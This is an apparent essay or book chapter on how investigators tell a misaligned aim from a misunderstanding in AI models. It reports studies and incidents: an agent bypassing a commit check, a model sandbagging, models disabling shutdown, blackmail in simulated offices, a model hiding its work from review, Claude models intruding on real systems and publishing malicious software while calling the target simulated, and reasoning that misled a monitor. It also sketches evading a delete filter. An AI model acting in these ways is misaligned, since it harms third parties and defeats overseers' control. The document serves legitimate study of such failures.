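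The arithmetic also supports the critics, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail check equals the success rate. If that rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), and dividing the variance by the error gives p. A model that deletes a protected file in one run out of 50 therefore scores 0.98, whatever causes the deletion. Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the research team, answered a related worry by arguing that a model secretly pursuing its own ends would consistently produce the wrong outcome, which would show up as bias. That is true if the model acts on its aim whenever it can, but a model that did so only occasionally on each task would look mostly random. The measure is safer for comparing groups of runs with similar success rates, as was done with longer and shorter attempts.

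*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. One reason for caution is that Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted. They warn that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve if the reward is wrong. The goblin reward was a mild mismatch of this kind. The commercial models in the study also date from 2025 and are well behind the best ones now. The study is good evidence that many failures on long, difficult tasks can be explained without a wrong aim, but weaker evidence about how today's most capable agents fail when training rewards the wrong thing.

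### Do models have motives at all?

A more basic objection is that talk of aims assumes human-like motives that language models may not have. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list several other reasons a model might act as if it had a troubling goal. It might be following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role the prompt suggests, or applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded, such as "finish the task". They don't reject human-like descriptions, but they want stronger evidence for claims about a model's motives than for claims about its behaviour.

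*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats goal misgeneralisation and emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by training on insecure code, as kinds of unintended generalisation. But when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on unpopular tastes in art and design, an automated judge still classed 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. In another test, they scored the same set of answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of a few per cent may therefore come partly from unusual training data or a strict judge, and by itself is weak evidence about a model's motives.

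The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also raises the possibility that a model is "split-brained". One circuit might drive an action while another represents it as wrong, or the model might hold a belief at one point in the text and not at the next. There would then be no single answer to what the model wanted. The CoinRun agent is a simple example, since its actor ran through the wall while its critic valued stopping at it.

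The essay's reply is close to Dennett's. It treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across different contexts, without assuming it resembles a human desire. On this view, "go right" counts as a motivation for the CoinRun agent because it predicts what the agent does at a permeable wall, even though the critic disagrees. People are inconsistent too, and we still explain much of what they do by their aims.

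This reply works, but if any simple factor that predicts behaviour counts as a motivation, then a fondness for goblins does too, and the word no longer implies that the model will look for another route when someone blocks the usual one. An investigator who wants to claim that has to test it separately. The reply also fails when no simple factor predicts the model's behaviour. Suppose an assistant deletes protected files in one kind of project, guards them in another, and does either at random in a third. Then "it wants tidy folders" is not a useful explanation, and a list of the conditions under which it deletes files would help the engineer more.

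## Telling a wrong aim from a misunderstanding

Even if no single aim explains everything an assistant does, we can still ask whether an assistant that deleted a file knew the user wanted to keep it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a bad action as a mistake if the model causes harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the model knows that the action violates the user's intent and goes ahead anyway.

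A wrong aim and a misunderstanding need different repairs. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the program that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds every delete command until a person approves it should be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, perhaps by emptying the program's file instead of deleting it, and the company would need stronger and more expensive defences.

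The essay lists ten cases in which an alarming action had a more ordinary explanation. In one, researchers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up results of its own. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore. In another, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a prompt to improve a weaker model's maths. It often copied in the answers to the practice questions, but stopped when the harness made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

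The essay's cases were selected to show that benign explanations exist, so we can't use them to estimate how common such explanations are. The label "benign" is also debatable, even among investigators who agree on why a model acted. In one of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview used aggressive methods that users would not have endorsed, apparently because it was overzealous about finishing their tasks. Anthropic has since counted reckless actions by the same model as a form of misalignment.

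### Reading the reasoning, then changing the situation

The essay calls this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper by the same group, describes a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought and list possible reasons for the action. They then change the prompt or the environment in ways that should produce different results depending on which reason is correct. Because a chain of thought can misrepresent what drives a model, they use it only as a source of hypotheses. Nobody can check the conclusions against a known correct answer, so the researchers look for agreement between experiments that could go wrong in different ways.

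They practised on six simulated tasks in which models do something worrying. In a task about deliberately scoring badly on a maths test, DeepSeek R1 had access to a document describing what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. R1 often read this as an instruction to do badly. This misreading is plausible because R1's training tasks seldom included irrelevant documents.

The fullest case study concerns laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library to block commits (changes saved to the project's history) while the code contained type errors, which are places where it uses the wrong kind of data. It then had to commit one small file, but the check blocked the commit because the library already contained many type errors. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of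 runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding work. If it was, it should take the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked what someone else ought to do, but it never did.

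They next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would reveal it. A model hiding something should pick the narrow option more often after cheating than after honest work, but Kimi didn't. The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment.

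They are right to be cautious about the second result. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test, or found the choice confusing. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide what it did, as people often are when they take a shortcut. Rare concealment is also easy to miss. If 200 runs produced 26 workarounds and Kimi had a 1-in-20 chance of hiding each one, the chance of seeing no concealment would be about 26% (0.95^26).

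Some actions have several causes that are hard to separate. Aditya and Gerson had the model Kimi K2.5 improve a fundraising email to investors. They left a legal review among the company's files that showed the main client used the product to surveil a population in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did this when the researchers replaced the review with mundane content. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when they also removed several other reasons. Changing the country to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed some of the stronger reasons.

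The researchers also changed who would receive the email:

| Recipient | Runs in which Kimi disclosed its concerns |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If Kimi's main aim had been to expose wrongdoing, it should have told the reporter and the regulator at least as often as the board. Its aim seems to have had more to do with whether the recipient had money at stake. Its explanations would not have revealed this, because it endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the reason it cited most often even though the ethical content had the largest effect.

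A model's answers can also depend on whose action it is judging. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers asked about this in the same run, Kimi called its action legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did when they asked about the same action in the third person. The third-person answers show that Kimi could recognise the problem, but not that it had recognised it when it opened the file.

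The method also depends on models continuing to write readable reasoning. Some researchers think a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour would be enough. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that an investigator would still have to know which question to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.5 had mistaken a page of defamation for an attack.

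### Models that avoided being shut down

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and a warning that their computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when instructed to allow it to run. Palisade has run more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The results attracted attention because the behaviour looked like a drive for self-preservation.

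Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind suggested instead that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority. In the original set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of runs. Adding a warning raised this to 84%, and stating which instruction had priority raised it to 100%. A model that valued its own survival above its instructions would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification.

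However, some resistance remained when Palisade clarified its own instructions. The two findings may not conflict, since DeepMind's figures are for one model and Palisade tested many. Even for Gemini, a perfect score over a limited number of runs can't rule out occasional resistance.

Critics object that the original behaviour was worrying even if the models had no wish to survive. A model that reasons "I can't finish these problems if I'm switched off, so I should prevent the shutdown" gets its motive to resist from an ordinary task. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this pattern, which would apply to almost any task. DeepMind replies that the models were trying to do what the user wanted but had misjudged the priorities. Once it was clear that the shutdown came first, the task no longer gave them a reason to prevent it.

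DeepMind's explanation of Gemini's behaviour is the better one, but it doesn't entirely answer the objection. Users will often give instructions that conflict in ways they haven't noticed, and no developer can add a clarifying sentence to every prompt. If the developer wants a model to allow a shutdown whenever it is unsure, 7% compliance is a failure even if every refusal began with a misunderstanding. The developer would have to train the model to settle such conflicts in favour of the shutdown.

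### Blackmail and the wording of the prompt

Anthropic has also tested models in simulated offices where they learn that someone plans to replace or delete them, and where they could use blackmail to prevent it. Some did, which again suggested self-preservation. But the prompt included a sentence telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed this sentence, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The essay also reports that Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed someone.

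These results show that the 86% rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave in an ordinary office, but they don't show that the blackmail was a mistake. The sentence gave the model no false information, and a model that threatens someone because a prompt encouraged it to think about its goals has not misunderstood what a threat is. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation. Stated aims and hints in prompts are easy to vary, and *Propensity Inference* (2026) does this systematically, measuring how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changes across 11 simulated environments when, for example, the prompt gives the model a goal or describes its reasoning as private.

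Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct weighs goals against harms. They first asked it to compare goals in pairs, saying which would be worse to lose, and to compare harms in the same way. They used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then gave the model choices in which it could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. Added together, the two scores explained over half of the variation in how the model resolved held-out conflicts. The model leaned more towards the harmful action when the goal was more important and more towards refusal when the harm was more severe.

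Such a pattern is hard to explain as confusion, because a confused model's choices would not follow the stakes so closely. But a consistent trade-off in a brief question does not establish that a settled aim guides the model at work. The researchers therefore presented the same conflicts in several forms, from brief questions to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search for the relevant facts. The model refused more often in a fictional setting and took harmful actions more often when it had to respond with a tool call. It took harmful actions less often the more it had to discover for itself.

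Low rates in such tests can be misleading. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

harmful-action rate = (share of runs that reach a decision) × (share of those decisions that are harmful)

Suppose two models each do harm in 5% of runs. The first always reaches a decision and refuses 95% of the time. The second usually fails to find the relevant emails, so it reaches a decision in only 10% of runs, and it does harm in half of those runs. It would become much more dangerous if it got better at searching. In the agentic tests, Qwen2.5's harm rates were low mostly because many runs never reached a decision. Qwen2.5 is old and weak by current standards, so its preferences may not carry over to newer models, but the same calculation applies to them.

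Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. However, a model can improve on well-known scenarios without improving as much on untested ones.

### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a target machine belonging to an invented company. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

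In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

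The investigators read the models' reasoning, asked follow-up questions at chosen points and examined activations. They also relied on resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the transcript. The three incidents they studied in depth were quite different.

| Model | What it said about its target | What stopped it in edited replays |
|---|---|---|
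| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Starting its reasoning with a statement that the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet |

Opus 4.7's case is the closest to a misunderstanding. The model came across a real company with almost the same name as the invented one and assumed that the organisers had included it. When the investigators added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model still acted against it in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. The operator's note reduced it to zero. So the model's actions depended on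 whether it thought it had permission. But it was careless as well as mistaken, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when the investigators asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had.

The internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. It then ran tests to find out whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while separate copies of it judged 66% of the same evidence that way. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. That may have been lucky, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would reach an even chance after about 120 actions, but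 if its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped.

Its instructions had also given it no good way to give up. When the investigators added a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, in every replay the model used it within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

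### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most serious. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security companies that check new software in isolation. One of the systems exposed credentials that the model used to enter a company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

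To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the system was real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. After 72% of them, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the remaining cases it didn't address whether the evidence was real.

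The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But even when the original took a position, it almost always chose "simulated". It had one good reason to do so, since it had read in its prompt that there was no internet access. If this made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each sign of realism was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then seven independent signs would be enough to make the real internet more likely (2^7 = 128). The signs weren't fully independent, because a good simulation would produce many of them together, but the model saw far more than seven and its view barely changed.

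The investigators then edited the transcript to find out whether the stated belief was driving the actions.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, added just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | It never used the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan |
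| A reminder of which systems were in scope, immediately before the next action | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of replays |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it was sure the target was simulated, the first edit should have made it act less often. It didn't, so the stated belief can't be the whole explanation. The model wasn't completely indifferent either, since it avoided the real repository after the explicit statement. It seems to have continued whenever it wasn't certain the target was real. In one follow-up conversation, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

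Other answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The model admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the software, it almost never did. After the harness compacted the history, the rate rose to about 40%, possibly because the model's own earlier arguments had kept it low.

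Evidence from the model's activations is weaker. A natural-language autoencoder puts activations into words. Its descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called the environment simulated. Some descriptions also mentioned building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that such descriptions rarely contain the cause of a behaviour, and Anthropic itself treats the activation evidence as inconclusive.

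The division into mistakes and misalignment doesn't fit this case well. Mythos 5 did not clearly know that it was harming anyone, as misalignment requires, but it had recognised the risk too often for this to be a simple mistake. Anthropic's word "reckless" seems right, because criminal law applies it to people who consciously take an unjustified risk, without requiring that they know the harm will happen. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly suggests that misbehaviour in current models comes from "subconscious" drives combined with motivated reasoning, with no coherent wrong goal behind them.

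The incident also shows that starting an investigation with the chain of thought can mislead the investigator. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An investigator who reads the reasoning first should also read the actions without it.

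Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### A faulty input and a faulty disposition

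Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The open connection was therefore a cause, and so was the prompt's false statement that there was no connection. The reminder experiment suggests that a third problem with the input, the missing list of permitted systems, also mattered. These problems don't show that the fault lay entirely with whoever set up the tests.

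To test whether the weights also mattered, the investigators gave the same transcripts to other models. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in only about 23% of replays from the point where it had committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 declined every time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. The input was the same, so the difference must come from the weights. The harm therefore depended on both the open connection and the model's disposition, just as the deleted file in the earlier example depended on both the new prompt and the new weights. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, and a more careful model would probably have prevented it too.

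This swap is limited because the replacement models were continuing a plan another model had begun, and the replays covered only one turn. The ranking also varied between transcripts, since Opus 5 almost always continued the attack when replayed from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises in which the only solution was out of bounds, and let each model work from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, and models sometimes correctly said that their surroundings were simulated.

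Anthropic expects Claude to behave well even when other safeguards fail. By that standard, Mythos 5's disposition was at fault as well as the misconfiguration. Opus 4.7's mistake is more excusable because its target shared a name with the company it was supposed to attack, but it still failed to check.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The investigators wrote 12 scenarios designed to provoke such reasoning and had a model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older Claude models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, Mythos 5 about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 below 2. Mythos 5 did worst on the simulated capture-the-flag exercises but not on this measure, so biased reasoning alone may not explain why it was so willing to act.

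Next they searched the records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, for example when a model decided that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because no test would detect it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or program was only simulated. Many of these episodes came from flawed computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation, but it may have learned to assume this whenever it was unsure.

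Neither habit became more common as training went on, so Anthropic concludes that the rewards were not consistently encouraging them. This is reasonable evidence against the simple explanation that training rewarded the model for deceiving itself, but it doesn't exclude a contribution from rewards for related behaviour. None of the eight production models took part in a simulated attack on another company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tests took part in 38% of runs. Training on flawed tests can therefore produce such conduct, though nobody has shown that it did so in Mythos 5.

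The clearest result concerns training exercises that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5. The exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of the model with early forms of them and one without. There were weak signs that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now calls a mistake.

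In a later experiment, the investigators continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a broader set of such exercises. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models started from the same weights, so this is good evidence that the exercises help. But the habit was already present at the checkpoint, so leaving the exercises out of later training can't have created it, only allowed more of it to remain.

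## How higher-level and lower-level explanations fit together

Anthropic explained the Mythos 5 incident largely by the model's recklessness. Every command the model issued also came from additions and multiplications on chips, and recklessness would not appear in a complete record of that arithmetic. Both explanations can be true, but it is harder to say how they are related, and what an explanation based on aims and dispositions adds for someone who already has the record.

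### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr divided questions about an information-processing system into three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and which steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

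One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. It computes a sum, and addition is appropriate because people expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods doesn't affect the total. The register might add decimal digits from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column passes 9. Its physical parts might be toothed wheels or transistors.

A cash register can fail at any of these levels. If it charges full price for goods on special offer, the bill will be wrong even if it adds correctly. If it never carries, it computes 17 + 18 as 25. A worn wheel may make it occasionally skip a digit, and this is the only one of the three faults that needs a mechanic.

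Two systems can also compute the same thing by different algorithms. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), which applies Marr's levels to machine learning, describes a study of neural networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could start with the innermost brackets, computing 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and reverse signs inside the brackets where necessary, computing 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. The final answers agree, but just after reading the 3, a network using the first method should hold −1 and one using the second should hold 6. Probes trained on the networks' activations fitted the running total better.

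How a network fails depends partly on the algorithm it uses. A network that evaluates an arithmetic expression from the innermost brackets outward has to store every unfinished part, so we would expect deep nesting to overload it. A network that keeps a running total has less to store, but if it tracks the brackets incorrectly, it will add where it should subtract.

Weights fit awkwardly into Marr's scheme because they are numbers that many kinds of chip can store, yet they don't look like the steps of an algorithm. Zednik points out that developers often can't tell in advance whether changing one weight will transform a system's behaviour or have no visible effect. Algorithmic-level explanations therefore usually refer to what groups of neurons represent.

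### Do breakdowns force us to a lower level?

Dennett describes three stances for predicting what a system will do, which roughly parallel Marr's levels. In the highest, the intentional stance, we predict a system's behavior from its beliefs and aims. In the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the physical stance, we use the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The higher stances save effort, but they assume that the lower levels are working properly.

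Dennett's main example was a chess computer. Its opponent can usually do well by assuming that it wants to win and will find good moves. If someone has unplugged the computer, that assumption is useless, and the opponent can predict that nothing will happen only by taking the physical stance. Dennett therefore reserved the physical stance mainly for breakdowns.

Many hardware failures have to be explained at the physical level. When the loss at ByteDance spiked on some restarts and not on others, the engineers could not have worked out why from a description of what the program was meant to do. But some breakdowns can be explained without going down to physics. When Anthropic's servers dropped the most probable token, the chips were working, and the engineers found the cause in the design of the software.

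A system that competently pursues a wrong aim is a harder case for Dennett. The CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin failed by its developers' standard, and anyone who assumed it wanted the coin made bad predictions. But an observer could predict what the agent would do, even at the permeable wall, by replacing "get the coin" with "go right", without moving to a lower stance.

Dennett could answer that the agent had not broken down. He treats natural selection as a kind of designer, and training shaped this agent similarly, by reinforcing whatever worked when the coin was at the right-hand end. The agent did what training had shaped it to do, and only the observer's guess about its aim was wrong. This is a good defence, but it means a failure alone is no reason to move to a lower level. An investigator should first check whether a different aim or belief would predict the behaviour.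 Even if one does, engineers will still need the lower levels to find out how training produced that aim and which weights to change.

### One aim, many sets of weights

Philosophers say that one set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. If a model's aims supervene on its weights, two copies with identical weights must have the same learned objective. They can still act differently, because they may receive different prompts or pick different tokens at random. (Strictly, the serving software belongs with the weights here, since a change in how it picks tokens could alter behaviour across all inputs.)

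Supervenience is useful in debugging. Suppose an assistant kept protected files all last week but now deletes them in every project. If its learned objective has changed, the weights or the serving software must have changed too. An engineer can check both by comparing the current files with last week's. If the files are identical, the cause must be something else, perhaps a new system prompt or a faulty chip.

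A model's aim depends on its weights, but different weights can produce the same aim, which philosophers call multiple realisation. For example, an engineer can put a layer of four neurons in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), moving their connections with them, and the network will still compute the same function with its weights in different places. In a less trivial example from the experiments of Ma and colleagues, models trained on faulty and healthy machines had almost identical losses although their weights had drifted apart.

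### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used these ideas to attack the view that mental states are distinct from brain states but still cause behaviour. Applied to a model that deletes a file, Kim's exclusion argument goes as follows:

1. The aim is not identical to the weights, because other weights could realise the same aim.
2. The weights are enough to produce the deletion, given the input, the software and the random choice of tokens.
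3. If something is enough to cause an event, nothing distinct from it also causes the event, unless the two are independent causes, like the two arsonists who each drop a match.
4. The aim and the weights are not independent, because the aim depends on the weights.
5. Therefore, the aim does not cause the deletion.

Kim preferred to solve this by giving up the first premise case by case. This particular model's aim would then be a feature of its weights and would cause whatever that feature causes. The drawback is that "it wants tidy folders" would no longer name a single cause that two different models could share.

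Critics object that the same argument would deny the weights any causal role too. The voltages in the memory chips are also enough to produce the deletion, and many different patterns of voltage can store the same weight. Yet loading different weights onto the same chips plainly changes what a model does. Kim replied that a whole can have causal powers that its parts lack, so causation need not occur only at the level of the smallest particles. That reply may work for the mass of a brick, but it is less clear that it works for a number in memory, which is an abstract description of the chip's state in much the way that an aim is an abstract description of the weights.

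### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo (1992) argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what made the difference and leave out what did not. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so red is the better candidate for the cause. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two do not compete as causes, and Yablo therefore rejects the third premise of Kim's argument.

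An aim may relate to the weights in the same way. If the assistant would still have deleted notes.txt even with small changes to thousands of its weights, then its exact weights are like scarlet and its aim of tidiness is like red.

One objection is that scarlet still seems to be a cause, even if mentioning it gives needless detail. We might then be able to use proportionality to pick out good explanations, but not to identify causes. Laura Franklin-Hall (2016) also objected that proportionality depends on the alternatives we consider. If the only other triangle in the experiment is blue, then "scarlet or blue" predicts the pecking just as well as "red or not red". Similarly, an engineer who is only choosing between this month's weights and last month's can say that this month's weights caused the deletions. Mentioning an aim would not improve that choice, but it becomes useful when the engineer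 considers weights that nobody has trained yet.

### Intervening on an aim

Retraining the assistant changes its weights as well as its aims, so it isn't a clean test of whether an aim caused the deletions. If engineers retrain it to care less about tidiness and the deletions stop, the aim seems at first to meet Woodward's definition of a cause, because changing it changed the outcome.

Woodward replied that the requirement to hold other things fixed should not extend to what the aim depends on by its nature. If it did, nobody could show that heating a balloon makes it expand, because nobody can raise the temperature of the air while keeping the motion of its molecules the same. Michael Baumgartner objected that this exemption leaves the test unable to settle the dispute with Kim. Retraining would have the same result even if the weights were the only cause and the aim had no effect.

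Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) showed that exclusion can also work in the opposite direction. They count something as a cause if the effect would be present whenever it was present, and absent whenever it was absent, in situations close to the actual one. Suppose an assistant has the aim of tidiness and deletes notes.txt, and engineers then test two kinds of altered model:

| Source of the deletion | Slightly different weights, same aim | Retrained to remove the aim | What makes the difference |
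|---|---|---|---|
| The aim of tidiness | Still deletes the file | Keeps the file | The aim |
| One corrupted weight | Keeps the file once the weight is restored | Still deletes it if the weight stays corrupted | The particular weight |

In the first row, the cause is the model's aim rather than its exact weights, because other weights with the same aim would have had the same effect. In the second row, the cause is the corrupted weight rather than the aim. Engineers can investigate which of them matters by training several versions of a model from different random starting points.

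The result depends on which alternatives count as close, which can be controversial. Kim also thought of causation as one thing producing another, a stronger relation than making a difference. On that view, the physical processes in the chips may be the only things that ever produce a deletion.

For repair, it is enough that a factor makes a difference, because an engineer wants to know what to change. But Kim's argument is a good reason not to count the learned objective and the weights as separate contributions. Engineers can test two sets of weights with each of two prompts, but they can't combine two sets of weights with each of two learned objectives, because each set of weights comes with its own objective. It therefore makes no sense to attribute 14 points of a failure rate to the weights and another 14 to the objective.

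### Causal abstraction

Researchers need a way to check whether a higher-level account describes what happens inside a network or just tells a plausible story about it. Causal abstraction, set out formally in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provides one. It requires that an intervention on the network, translated into the terms of the higher-level account, has the result that the account predicts. In symbols,

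τ(N after change i) = A after change ω(i)

Here N is the network and A is a simpler algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. We can change the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or we can translate the change with ω and run the altered algorithm. The algorithm is a correct abstraction only if both routes give the same result for every change that ω covers.

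*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores this inner sum at some location, and then adds the third. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the inner sum should be 3 and the output 6. With 4, 5 and 6, the inner sum should be 9.

The researchers first run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but replace the inner sum with 9, the inner sum for 4, 5, 6, so it gives 9 + 3 = 12. They then make the same change in the network by activation patching. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 but replace the activations at the location suspected of holding the inner sum with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

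However, an output of 12 on this one pair of inputs is weak evidence. Each number in the second set is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so a location that stored the sum of any two of the numbers would give the same result. Taking the activations from a run on 4, 6, 9 separates the possibilities:

| What the location stores | Output after patching from 4, 5, 6 | Output after patching from 4, 6, 9 |
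|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of the first and third | 12 | 15 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 16 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 19 |

The full definition requires a match for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers working with larger networks test a sample and report the share of patches that give the predicted output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an exact abstraction if this share is 100%, and an approximate one otherwise.

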